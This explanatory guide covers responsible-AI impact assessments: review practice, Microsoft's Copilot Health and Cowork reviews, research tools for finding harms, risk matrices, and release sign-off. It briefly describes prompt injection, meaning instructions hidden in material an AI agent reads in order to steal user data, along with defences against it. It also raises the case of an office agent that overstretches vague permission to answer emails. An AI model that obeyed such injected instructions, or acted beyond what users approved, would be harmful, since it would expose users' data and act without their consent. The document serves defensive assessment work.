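| "We'll monitor for bias." | Which groups will you compare, and what result would make you switch the system off? | Patients with and without insurance. We haven't chosen a limit yet. |

The last answer is better even though it admits to a gap, because the team now has something to do before launch.

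Most of these follow-ups ask for a particular person, time or number. A form can also draw out some of this detail. Microsoft's *RAI Plan Template*, a more recent open-source form, has an "Impact Pathway" column in which the team describes how each impact would happen, which is difficult to do with just "bias" or "inaccuracy".

A reviewer can press a team too hard. A team that feels cross-examined may start to answer guardedly, and is then unlikely to volunteer problems the reviewer hasn't thought of.

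### Copilot Health and Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's transparency report describes two sensitive-use reviews in enough detail to show which risks came up and how each product addresses them. For Copilot Health, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified the risks of weak sources and missing context, which the product addresses with Harvard Health cards and follow-up questions. The team also brought in Microsoft's disability and accessibility specialists early in development. Before release, it interviewed or surveyed people from different socio-economic backgrounds about their expectations and safety concerns, and it limited the first release to US adults to match the people in that research. Other teams could sensibly adopt the same rule of releasing a product only to groups they have studied.

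The table pairs each risk in the review of Copilot Cowork, the office agent, with the measures that seem to address it. The pairing is partly guesswork because Microsoft lists the risks and measures separately.

| Risk raised | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Attacks through hidden instructions or prompts that get round the safeguards | Made the agent treat outside data with caution and warn the user about suspected attacks |
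| Harmful content | Added guardrails; made the agent refuse to profile people by protected characteristics |
| Inaccurate or unreliable behaviour | Required approval before the agent sends or changes anything, with an exception |

The sensitive-use reviewers identified these risks together with Microsoft's AI Red Team. The product team ran its own tests for them and then added safeguards. Cowork can access only data that its user could already open, and its output carries a notice that AI helped to produce it. The notice is for people who receive the emails, so Microsoft evidently considered non-users. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June.

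The exception in the last row of the table is worth a follow-up question. Cowork needs approval for each action that sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. If a manager types "deal with my inbox while I'm on the plane", she may want Cowork to sort her messages, but the agent could take it as permission to answer them. Microsoft doesn't explain how Cowork tells the difference. It also reports that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but doesn't say higher than what.

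All the Cowork risks are faults or attacks, as they were for Copilot Health. A reviewer using the guide's questions would also ask who gets hurt, and might identify a colleague whose private complaint Cowork forwards to the whole department.

It is hard to tell how much the reviews changed either product. By Microsoft's account, the Copilot Health team considered safety from the outset, so it may have planned the follow-up questions before any reviewer suggested them. Microsoft chose both case studies, and neither includes a disagreement or an idea that reviewers turned down. Its *Principles and approach* page links to four more, including a sensitive-use review of memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and these also describe released products.

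### Assessments at a streaming company

Independent evidence on these conversations is scarce, but one study examines them closely from inside a company. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, draws on 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming platform and interviews with eight employees. The paper does not name the platform, but two of its authors had written about impact assessments on Spotify's engineering blog in 2022.

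The company introduced central requirements for its algorithms in 2021. Each product team got a trained representative, who helped it complete the assessment, reviewed the answers and turned them into a plan of work. The form had more than two dozen questions. The researchers analysed the answers to nine of them, including these:

- What are realistic worst-case scenarios for how errors might affect people and society?
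- Where might the system's performance vary?
- What obstacles make it hard to test the system?
- If you could have outside advice or an outside audit, what would you most want?

The question about outside advice is especially clever because an engineer who would never write "our fairness testing is poor" may happily ask for an expert to review the fairness testing.

The teams identified harms that an outsider would struggle to guess. One system made playlists from an artist's back catalogue, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, which excluded newcomers. Fraud detection could flag genuine listeners and make them verify their accounts again. Recommendations could be less relevant in countries where the service had just launched, because the company had little data on listeners there.

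The researchers sorted the teams' difficulties into three categories. The technical difficulties were mostly about measurement. Teams did not know how to test a model for fairness, or how large a gap between groups should count as a problem. Some systems had to assemble content within a tenth of a second, which limited the analysis they could run.

The company's infrastructure caused other difficulties. Reorganisations had left teams in charge of old systems that they barely understood. Systems also fed into one another, so a team could find a harm that came from another team's system and have little power to get it fixed. This is a problem for reviewers who question one team at a time. With HEROS, for example, the bed allocation team might know that the medical records are unreliable, but only another department could correct them.

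The third group was about time and priorities. Teams often lacked the engineers to run the tests that the central guidance called for. When teams found problems themselves, they struggled to put them ahead of other commitments, at least until the company made this work an official priority.

Teams wanted detailed playbooks, alert thresholds, and examples of colleagues who had done the work well. Some asked for a specialist to join the team, and others for a central group they could consult. Ashar and colleagues recommend building assessments around actions that a team can take, and warn against treating them as checklists or as records of everything that could go wrong. They found that appeals to "the right thing to do" did not always motivate people, particularly when the process felt like overhead. Recognition from leaders helped, and Ashar and colleagues suggest including the work in goals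 and performance reviews.

They also report that the assessments led to better recommendations and search, less use of personal data and some extra safety mechanisms. They don't count these changes and had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have happened anyway. The product teams had identified most of these systems as high priority, which may also make the results look better than they would across the whole company.

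### Choices in running a review

A reviewer can send questions in advance or ask them in a meeting. Written answers leave a record and give an engineer time to look up what data the system uses, but the engineer can also easily write "N/A" and move on. In a meeting, the reviewer can notice if two engineers disagree about what happens when the system fails. It is probably best to collect the facts in writing and keep the meeting for harms, because a team that spends the hour explaining its product will have no time to discuss who could get hurt.

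Another choice is whether to show the team the harms catalogue before or after it comes up with its own harms. If people see the catalogue first, they tend to stick to its headings and stop looking once they have an example of each. If they never see it, they may omit a harm that any list would have included. In the guide, Microsoft combines the two approaches by having teams brainstorm uses and benefits freely, then giving them prompts for harms.

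The streaming company gave teams guidance and examples, then invited them to add harms that the material did not describe. The harms the teams reported most closely resembled those in two academic frameworks, one by Kate Crawford and the other by Shelby and colleagues. The company had trained the teams on Crawford's framework, so anchoring may explain part of the resemblance.

The safest order is for everyone to write down harms alone for ten minutes, compare lists, and only then open the catalogue. Writing alone first keeps people from anchoring on what the most senior person says, and the team can still use the catalogue to find harms that everyone missed. Researchers have also tried using stories and language models to prompt more ideas.

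Which questions are worth asking depends on how far along the product is. Early in development, the HEROS team could still choose to predict when patients are ready to leave, but it could only guess how often nurses would overrule the system. After a pilot, the team would know how often nurses did so, but it would have to start again to change what the system predicts.

A smaller example is an agent from Microsoft's IT department that tells employees what the campus restaurants are serving. Microsoft suggests it could be especially helpful for people with allergies. During design, a reviewer could ask what happens if the kitchen changes a recipe at noon. Just before release, the reviewer could change a menu and see how long the agent's answers take to reflect the change.

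The reviewer also has to decide who should take part. Under the 2022 template, reviewers confirm that the assessment drew on different kinds of expertise, such as engineering, design and data science. These experts could all come from the product team, and the only person the template requires to check that it is complete is the product manager, who may also have the most to lose from a delay.

The most useful guest for HEROS would be a night nurse. A former patient who went home too early would also help, though companies seem to find it harder to arrange for such a patient to attend. Ashar and colleagues say their assessments lacked direct contact with people who may have experienced harm. Copilot Health's makers consulted clinicians and members of the public, but mainly to judge an existing product.

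It may also help if the reviewer asks to speak to an engineer alone. An engineer who knows that the pilot went badly may not mention it in front of a manager who has promised a launch date.

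## Helping teams notice harms they would miss

A reviewer can only follow up on what a team has written, and some teams believe their product can't hurt anyone. For example, a team building a code-completion tool might read a list of harms involving loans, policing and job applications and write "N/A" in every box.

Researchers have used stories, warnings, diagrams and language models to try to help teams notice harms they would miss. In most of their experiments, they count the harms people write down, because it is much harder to find out whether listing more harms protects people.

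### Teams with nothing to report

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to do responsible-AI (RAI) work. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three meetings of the central governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions, and interviewed two champions and three data scientists. This gave them about 22 hours of observation. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that the data scientists largely ignored both.

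One data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation, and traced only the data sources she needed for her own task. Another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended. When the researchers asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

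The governance team had coached people, explained its goals and followed up, so more of this seemed unlikely to help. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is part of the cause. The data scientists had heard so much about race and gender bias that they may have assumed a project without either had no problems. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they worked from notes at a single organisation that didn't allow recordings. But other studies have also found teams treating these forms as a formality.

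### Stories about a team's own product

Nahar and colleagues therefore tried showing people a short story about their own system hurting somebody. In one example, software schedules lift repairs, and David is the only employee who uses the accessible lift. Because that lift gets little use, the software keeps delaying its repairs until the lift breaks down and traps him for hours during a shareholder meeting. A team could easily miss this harm, because the software only needs data on how often people use each lift, not on who they are.

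The researchers call these "sticky stories", after a book about memorable ideas. They wanted the stories to be concrete, severe, surprising, relevant and different from one another. A single prompt to a language model tended to produce bland stories about race and gender, so they split the work into steps:

1. The user describes the system, its purpose and a typical use.
2. The software starts from a fixed list of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities.
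3. A language model lists people the system could affect, including unlikely ones. For a film recommender, these might include producers whose income depends on whether it recommends their films.
4. The model adds details such as age and ethnicity, then writes stories that pair each type of harm with each kind of person.
5. The model writes new stories, using the first ones as examples of what to avoid.
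6. The software sorts the stories into ten clusters by similarity and samples from the five smallest, where the unusual ones should be.
7. The model makes these stories more concrete and severe. A second model checks them, and the first revises any weak ones up to three times.
8. The model picks the two stories with the most serious harm.

To check the result, the researchers generated 120 stories this way and 120 with a single prompt, covering 15 applications such as voice assistants and demand forecasting. They had GPT-4o, the model that had written the stories, judge whether each one had four of the qualities, answering yes or no. It rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, against 35% of the ordinary ones, and 99% as severe, against 68%. It rated every sticky story as concrete but fewer than 2% of the ordinary ones. It rated fewer of the sticky stories as relevant (89% against 98%),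 because some were too melodramatic to relate to.

Because a model judging its own stories may be biased, one researcher rated 30 stories separately. The researcher and the model agreed closely except on severity, where the model had scored the ordinary stories too high. The ratings therefore seem fair, but they mostly confirm that the software works as designed, since two of its steps select for severity.

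### What the stories did for 29 practitioners

To avoid volunteers who were already committed, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. They received 291 responses and got usable results from 29 people.

Each person completed two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment for a project of their own, thinking aloud as they worked. They did the first section without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones. The table shows the averages.

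| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New subcategories in the second section | 0.54 | 1.88 |

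According to the paper's introduction, people with sticky stories spent "10 times more" time identifying harms, but the averages show that they spent twice as long as people with ordinary stories. The larger figure may come from comparing how much each group's time rose between sections, although that doesn't give exactly ten either. In the introduction, the gain in new categories is also rounded up to five times from about four and a half, which amounts to roughly one extra category per person.

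The group that later saw sticky stories spent less time on the first section, before anyone had seen a story, which makes its increase in time look larger. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for this. But extra time can come from confusion or reading as well as thought. People could ask for up to three more stories, and one participant spent 31 minutes on five stories.

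The participants' comments as they worked are more convincing than the timings. One participant, who worked on code generation, said that societal harms in the field were "very low", spent two minutes on the first section and listed nothing. After reading the sticky stories, this person called them very implausible, but then admitted that a coding tool could work worse on code written by people who don't use English. Someone who saw ordinary stories instead picked the most relevant one and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it". Six people left the first section blank. Five of them then saw sticky stories, and all five added harms. The sixth saw ordinary stories and left the second section blank too.

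The stories made little difference to the five participants who already championed responsible AI. A company might therefore get the most from the stories by saving them for teams that answer "N/A".

Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection and adopting stricter labelling standards. The three who had seen ordinary stories had done little. This is encouraging, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified the reported changes.

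### Crossing people with errors

The sticky stories were compared only with a single simple prompt, although a more systematic method already existed. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a tool that fills a grid with possible harms, with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each way the system could go wrong. For a hiring system, the rows include the applicant, other applicants, the hiring manager and the applicant's family. One column is the false negative, where the system rejects a qualified applicant.

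Each cell of the grid becomes an unfinished story, or vignette, in which the reader imagines being the applicant whom the system wrongly found unqualified. It ends with "you may be harmed because...". The vignettes are in the second person because crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) seemed to engage more deeply with that form in early trials.

In the main experiment, 98 crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 completed vignettes about five imaginary systems for hiring, loans, disease diagnosis, content moderation and monitoring workplace messages. The researchers judged only 7% of the 4,113 answers to be nonsense or not harms, but they had already rejected and replaced about 40% of the crowd workers' responses for problems such as gibberish and inattention.

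The harms described in the answers varied with the kind of error. Answers about a content moderation system missing a toxic post included more harms from demeaning portrayals of people, while answers about it flagging an innocent post included more lost jobs and opportunities. A team that writes only "the classifier may be inaccurate" would probably think of one of these harms and forget the other.

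Buçinca and colleagues also found that crowd workers and GPT-3 together covered a wider range of harms than either did alone. In the hiring case, their combined answers covered 13.6 kinds of harm per stakeholder, against about 11 for each source separately. But the combined set had six answers per vignette instead of three, so it would probably have covered more even if both sources tended towards the same harms. A better reason to use both is that the crowd workers wrote more about legal trouble and reputations, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and people's well-being.

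The researchers then interviewed nine responsible-AI professionals, seven of them from one large technology company. The interviewees first thought of harms themselves, then browsed the tool's list. All nine found sensible harms they believed they would have missed. One had considered a content moderation system without thinking of the content moderators, whose work is very stressful.

The grid covers only what happens when a system makes mistakes, so it has no column for a product that does harm while working as intended, as the interview tool could. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this gap and a similar one for deliberate misuse.

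### Warnings while a developer writes a prompt

People can now build an AI application by typing instructions to a language model, so they may have a working version before anyone mentions an impact assessment. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked ten Google employees whether they usually considered harms while writing prompts. Three of the four with responsible-AI expertise did, but none of the six without it did.

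The Farsight tool works inside the page where the developer writes the prompt. A symbol warns of possible risks, and clicking it opens a sidebar with news reports about similar AI systems, along with uses and harms suggested by a language model. The developer can then open a tree diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and the harms to each, and edit or add to it.

The researchers tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each person listed the harms of an email summariser unaided, used one of three tools to examine a toxicity classifier, then listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. The tools were Farsight, a simpler version of it, and a document that combined Microsoft's Harms Modeling with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues.

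On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used the simpler version listed three more, and those who had used the document listed slightly fewer. The document's result is poor for two well-known catalogues, although people had only 25 minutes to use their long text. The researchers suggest that the document tired some people out.

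Participants also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started with ways the model could fail. Afterwards, more started with who would use the feature and for what, which the document also encouraged. One participant described moving from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about the people who use the product. This change of focus may be more valuable than finding a few extra harms.

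It is less clear whether the harms were any better. Seven raters scored each harm's likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced it, and Wang and colleagues found no significant change. But the raters barely agreed, averaging 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction. Participants also disagreed about what counts as a harm. Some thought it important that students who don't use a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, while others argued that an app can't harm people who don't use it.

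### Passing the design to colleagues

Designers and product managers may know much more than engineers about the people who use a product, but they can't question a design they don't understand. The web tool in *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help engineers explain their designs. An engineer describes the planned system in blocks, one for each stage, such as building the dataset, training and testing. Colleagues then use a question to examine each block. For the testing stage, one question is what success would mean for this system.

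The full version also has personas, which are imaginary users or other affected people. A reviewer can create one, such as a teenage film fan, and GPT-4 simulates that person's reaction to the plan.

The researchers recruited 18 practitioners and put them into six teams of strangers, each with an engineer, a product manager and a designer. The engineer wrote three plans, and the other two reviewed them separately. Reviewers found an average of 1.9 problems per plan with Google Docs and Microsoft's Harms Modeling, 3.7 with the blocks and questions, and 5.6 when they also had personas. The blocks and questions, which don't use a language model, therefore accounted for about half of the improvement.

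The engineers had also used the blocks to write the plans, so reviewers may have done better partly because the plans were clearer. Several reviewers complained about technical jargon in the Google Docs plans, but none did about the blocks. The experiment can't separate the effect of clearer plans from that of the questions. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which tool had produced each problem, rated those found with the new tool as more likely to occur but no more severe.

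Each plan went from the engineer to the reviewers once, and no engineer had to change anything in response. At a real company, an engineer might disagree with a colleague's concern or have no time to deal with it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool assumes engineers and reviewers will cooperate, and suggest testing it in ordinary workplaces.

### Language models and the assessment itself

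Other researchers have used language models for more of the assessment. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) mentions several studies at Nokia Bell Labs in which models helped fill in impact assessment reports.

*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study published at a conference in April 2026, covered mitigations as well as risks. In it, 24 practitioners without privacy expertise assessed the privacy risks of AI product ideas. Some used a tool that offered suggestions from a language model, while others followed the same steps in a plain document. Thirteen independent privacy experts then judged the results.

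The experts judged both sets of assessments to be high quality, but rated those written with the model higher because the risks were more relevant, severe and clearly explained, and the mitigations suited them better. These ratings are stronger evidence than a count of harms, since an expert can mark down a long list of implausible ones. The assessments written with the plain document also did well, which suggests that the order of the steps helped even without a model. But no group worked without either version, so the study can't show how much the steps contributed.

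Earlier in the project, Lee and colleagues had interviewed 11 practitioners. One said misuse is hard to think about because people "don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad". Teams can use a model to generate examples of bad users, such as a stalker or a fraudster, so that no one on the team has to accuse their customers.

Real incidents can also help teams think of possible harms, but some people who tried Farsight found its news reports irrelevant to what they were building. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) addresses this problem using a collection of 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. The system compares a new product with past incidents on eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users, and on how similar their descriptions are. It shows the five closest incidents, and a language model describes how something similar could happen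 with the new product.

Another language model rated these recommendations as more relevant than those of a generic method in 86.2% of comparisons. The researchers checked a sample of its ratings against people's, but the figure itself still comes from the model. They also had 21 people try the system and used their feedback to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. The rate then rose to 91.4%, though part of that rise may come from changes to the judging criteria, which the researchers had also revised to reflect the feedback.

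The added features still make sense, because an incident involving a chatbot with no protection for children may have little relevance to one that only hospital staff can use.

### The work of sifting

A long list of harms creates work for its readers. The AHA! experiment produced 4,113 answers, more than 800 for each imaginary system. At a minute per answer, reading the list for one system would take nearly 14 hours. One professional whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed expected that most of the work would be "going through and filtering out what are the actionable harms". Another thought the length could be useful, since an executive who heard about 700 possible legal problems might pay for more legal help.

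A company could have a second model choose the most important harms, but that choice involves value judgements, such as whether a small loss for many people matters more than a disaster for one. Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about automating the choice.

Sticky stories avoid the long list by showing only two stories at first. However, the software picks them for severity, not likelihood. A team that maintains lifts might spend its time discussing David's story and never consider a more ordinary failure, such as its own product sending engineers to the wrong floor. The stories seem better suited to convincing a team that its product could hurt someone than to helping it decide what to fix first.

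None of these experiments followed products to release to see whether fewer people were hurt. The number of harms a team lists doesn't measure this, because a team can list many harms without changing the product to prevent any of them.

### Whether people stop thinking

Some of the professionals who tried AHA! wanted product teams to use it at the start, because many teams have no training and don't know where to begin. Others wanted teams to think for themselves first. One worried that teams would paste the tool's suggestions into the form and never learn to "flex this muscle". Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation can weaken critical thinking and skills, especially among junior staff.

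Some indirect evidence supports this worry. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, using it lowered the quality of the consultants' judgement by 19 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to overreliance. The consultants were not looking for harms, and newer models can do more, but a product team would also find it hard to tell when a confident answer is wrong.

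In the Farsight experiment, by contrast, people clearly learned something from the tool, since they listed more harms after the researchers had taken it away. They did so within the same session and for a similar product, so the effect may not last until the next project.

The format of the suggestions may explain part of the difference. Teams can copy a finished sentence such as "users may face discrimination" straight into an assessment, but they have to work out what a story about a man trapped in a lift means for their own product before they can use it.

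## Rating harms and deciding on release

A team with forty harms on its list can't prevent them all before launch, so it has to decide which to work on first and whether any is bad enough to stop the release. Teams usually start by rating each harm on several factors, such as how serious it is and how many people it could affect.

### Severity, scale, probability and frequency

Microsoft's Harms Modeling has four factors:

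- Severity is how acutely the technology could affect someone's well-being.
- Scale is how widely people could feel the effect.
- Probability is how likely the effect is.
- Frequency is how often a person or group would experience it.

Probability and frequency are easy to confuse. Suppose the interview tool garbles the speech of people with a certain accent, and one candidate in 200 has it. The probability for any one candidate is low, but someone with that accent could have the problem at every interview she attends. A team that considered only probability would rate this the same as a random glitch that spoils one interview in 200 and rarely affects the same person twice.

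Reversibility matters a great deal, but Microsoft's four factors don't include it. A candidate who misses out on one job can apply for another, but if the tool leaks a recording in which she describes an illness, the disclosure can't be undone. *Severity of a Negative Impact*, a page in the online reference work Open Risk Manual, does include reversibility, defining severity by an impact's scale, its scope and how hard it is to remedy.

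"Scale" there means how grave the impact is, which Microsoft calls severity, and "scope" means how widespread it is, which Microsoft calls scale. Two reviewers could therefore rate a harm differently even if they agree about its impact, so it helps to print the definitions on the form.

After rating the factors, the team gives each kind of harm an overall "potential" of low, moderate or high. In Microsoft's sample table, privacy loss, manipulation and emotional distress are high, dignity loss and social detriment are moderate, and the other five are low. Microsoft calls this a qualitative assessment for setting priorities and gives no formula for combining the factors. The team then asks the people who might be harmed for more information and tests ideas for dealing with the harms it rated highest.

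Microsoft admits that such rankings can be subjective. Its developer page *Identify potential harms* gives the example of a kitchen assistant that might give someone a recipe for a lethal poison or tell a cook to take the chicken out too early. A poison recipe would be worse, but wrong cooking times would be much more common. The team may not need to rank the two, since one person can block poison recipes while another checks the cooking times.

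Ratings also depend on who does the rating and how widely the product is used. C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from, adapted Microsoft's method. It made its first ratings internally, then consulted outside groups, including communities that the standard might harm disproportionately. It rated harms for the period when only a few organisations would use the standard, and expected the ratings to change after wider adoption. A product team could do the same, because a harm that is small in a pilot with three employers may be large once 300 use the tool.

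### Microsoft's bug bar

Security engineers have more practice at rating problems than responsible-AI teams do. Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems has four severity levels for security flaws: critical, important, moderate and low. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, the level depends on what the attacker can do. A flaw that lets the attacker steal another user's data is rated critical if that user doesn't have to click on anything, and important if they do.

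For some other flaws, the level depends on how confidential the data is. An attack that lets someone infer a sensitive attribute of a person in the training data is rated important if the data is confidential, moderate if it is general and low if it is public. Staff also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit. These criteria are fairly easy to apply because engineers can usually agree on, for example, whether an attack requires a click.

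Microsoft's published bug bar sets no severity levels for harmful content, although the company's transparency report describes it as setting them for content too. The bug bar lists 11 categories of content, including self-harm, hate speech, fairness and inappropriate language, and staff decide only whether a reported problem is in scope for investigation. A chatbot that swears and one that encourages suicide could therefore get the same label. An engineer with one critical security flaw and one unrated content problem will probably fix the security flaw first.

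The advice to rest a sore calf may not fit any of the categories. The closest covers false, misleading or incomplete content, but only if it was created to deceive or manipulate the public, and the health chatbot's advice was not. But Microsoft says that its list is not exhaustive and that it welcomes reports of other harms.

Content can be rated by severity. MIT's AI Incident Tracker scores harms from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using measurable criteria to make the scores more objective. However, it scores incidents that have already happened, while a team rating a product before release has to guess how many people will be hurt.

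### How a grid can mislead

A common way to combine ratings is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Suppose a company rates likelihood as low if it is under 10% and medium if it is from 10% to 50%, and rates severity as medium if a harm would affect between 100 and 10,000 people. The interview team then rates two faults, either of which would make each affected candidate miss out on a job.

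| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An update cuts off long answers | The tool mistakes a rare speech pattern for silence |
| Chance of happening | 9% | 11% |
| Likelihood on the grid | Low | Medium |
| People affected if it happens | 9,000 | 120 |
| Severity on the grid | Medium | Medium |
| Expected number affected | 810 | About 13 |

The grid ranks B above A, so the team would fix B first. But the expected number of people affected (the chance of the harm multiplied by the number it would affect) is about 60 times higher for A. The chances of the two harms are almost the same but fall in different bands. If it happened, A would affect 75 times as many people as B, but both numbers fall in the same wide band, so the grid doesn't show the difference.

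Moving the line from 10% to 8% would fix this pair but create the same problem for harms with chances of 7% and 9%. Adding more bands would make the errors smaller, but harms with similar chances could still fall on opposite sides of a line.

The risk analyst Anthony Cox called this "range compression". *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, summarises his finding that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when more likely harms tend to be less severe, as with A and B. That pattern is probably common in AI products, since a team is likely to notice and fix a fault that is both frequent and disastrous.

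The way people use rating scales makes the problem worse. The same post cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of all answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4, so in practice the scale had little more than two points. It also cites research showing that people interpret verbal descriptions of likelihood very differently, even with written guidance on what the words mean, so one reviewer might use "unlikely" to mean 2% and another 30%.

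The grids remain popular despite these criticisms. *Risk management*, an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, describes a search of oil industry papers from 2000 onwards that found 68 that both promoted risk matrices as best practice and demonstrated one.

### Why a rough grid can still help

The best argument for the grid is that nobody knows whether the chance of harm A is 9% or 11%. A new product has no history, and a precise figure may be a guess. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which is very critical of the method, acknowledges that people favour it when they have little or no data. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that matrices can produce timely results in a facilitated workshop. He also warns that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings.

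This is a good reason to use a grid to start a discussion. If an engineer puts a harm in the bottom corner and a recruiter puts it in the top one, they can find out what each knows that the other doesn't. It is a weaker reason for using the grid to decide what to fix first, because even bad estimates are sometimes good enough for a comparison. B would have the higher expected number only if the chance of A were below about 0.15%, so A would still come first even if the team's estimate were wrong by a factor of 50.

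A sensible compromise is for each person to place the harms on the grid alone, then for the group to discuss the differences and write a range of numbers beside each final rating. For A, they might write "2% to 20%, 5,000 to 10,000 candidates".

Expected numbers count a person who loses a job and one who loses an afternoon equally, so they work only for harms of similar severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of AI risks, shows one way to include severity. For each risk, experts divided 100% probability among five severity levels. A risk might have a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Scoring these levels from 1 to 5 gives a weighted average of 2.55. The chart also shows the chance of substantial or worse harm, which is 50% in this example.

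Experts can record a small chance of catastrophe this way instead of having to choose one box. But the average counts a catastrophe as only five times as bad as a negligible harm. A risk with a 60% chance of being negligible and a 40% chance of being catastrophic averages 2.6, while a risk certain to be substantial scores 3. The chart would place the certain risk higher on both measures, although most people would rather prevent the possible catastrophe.

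### The choices before release

Once the team has a ranking, it has more options than releasing the product or cancelling it. For the interview tool's problem with accents, they might be:

- Mitigate: train the transcription model on more accents.
- Restrict: sell the tool only to employers whose recruiters agree to listen to the recordings.
- Release in phases: start with three employers and compare rejection rates by accent.
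- Delay: wait until the gap in error rates falls below a set limit.
- Refuse: drop the feature that scores candidates out of ten.

Companies seem to like phased releases, which let them launch while limiting any harm. Microsoft first offered MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, to a select group of customers and then opened a public preview in August 2026. Google makes its models and products available around the world in stages to leave time for safety work on different languages and regions.

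A small first phase can miss rare harms, and the first users may be unusually careful or enthusiastic. A team will be tempted to treat a first month with few reported problems as proof of safety, so it should decide in advance what result would stop the expansion.

Mitigations can have drawbacks, as Microsoft found with its MAI-Image models. The team tested the first model without safeguards, added filters for prompts and pictures, and then tested it again with internal attacks and a public benchmark. In the final review, which covered child safety, the trampoline prompt produced unrequested pictures of children. Because of the "heightened risk profile" of child safety, Microsoft accepted a stricter filter that blocked more harmless pictures.

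The decision seems right, because blocking a harmless picture does much less harm than allowing a harmful one. A teacher who can't make a picture for a sports day poster can use a photograph instead, but a sexualised picture of a child can do lasting damage, and nobody can reliably delete every copy. Still, most pictures of people on a trampoline are innocent, so the case for a stricter filter depends on how many harmful pictures it prevents for each harmless one it blocks. Microsoft doesn't publish either number. Few people would object if the filter stopped one harmful picture for every 400 harmless ones, but the teacher would have a fair complaint if it stopped none.

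Human reviewers checked more than 2,000 images generated by the second model and found very few that were potentially harmful. All of these were ambiguous, such as an image of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft rated the model's risk as low and reports that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children.

A random sample of 2,000 images can't rule out a rare harm. If reviewers find no examples of some kind of image in the sample, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about one in 670. At that rate, a service that made a million images a day (an invented figure) would produce about 1,500 such images a day. Microsoft also ran automated tests and added more filters in the finished products, so its rating didn't depend on this review alone. But for a harm this severe, the targeted tests are much better evidence than the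 2,000 images.

### Who signs, and who can overrule them

The clearest public rules on sign-off cover the most capable models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) deals with dangers such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. Staff rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical before adding mitigations. A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards and another evaluation, and Microsoft can release it only if its rating falls to medium or low. If Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate a risk, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can.

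Microsoft bases its risk levels on descriptions of what a model can help people do. For biological and similar weapons, a model that gives "some assistance" to an expert working on a known threat is a medium risk, and Microsoft may release it. A model that gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with less training is a high risk. People could easily disagree about where assistance becomes uplift. Microsoft has not yet set levels for two of the dangers it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

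The executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the ratings from before and after mitigation, with a written recommendation. In it, staff must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers must also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in good faith.

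The process is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously. The framework doesn't specify who may act as a delegate. It also leaves unclear whether the board can reverse a release decision and whether a reviewer's objection must reach the officers.

Outsiders know even less about release decisions for ordinary products. Microsoft reports that assessment teams reviewed the MAI-Image results at every release checkpoint, but doesn't say whether they could have stopped the release. Google's Launch Review forum can presumably withhold approval from a model, but Google doesn't say who could overrule the forum.

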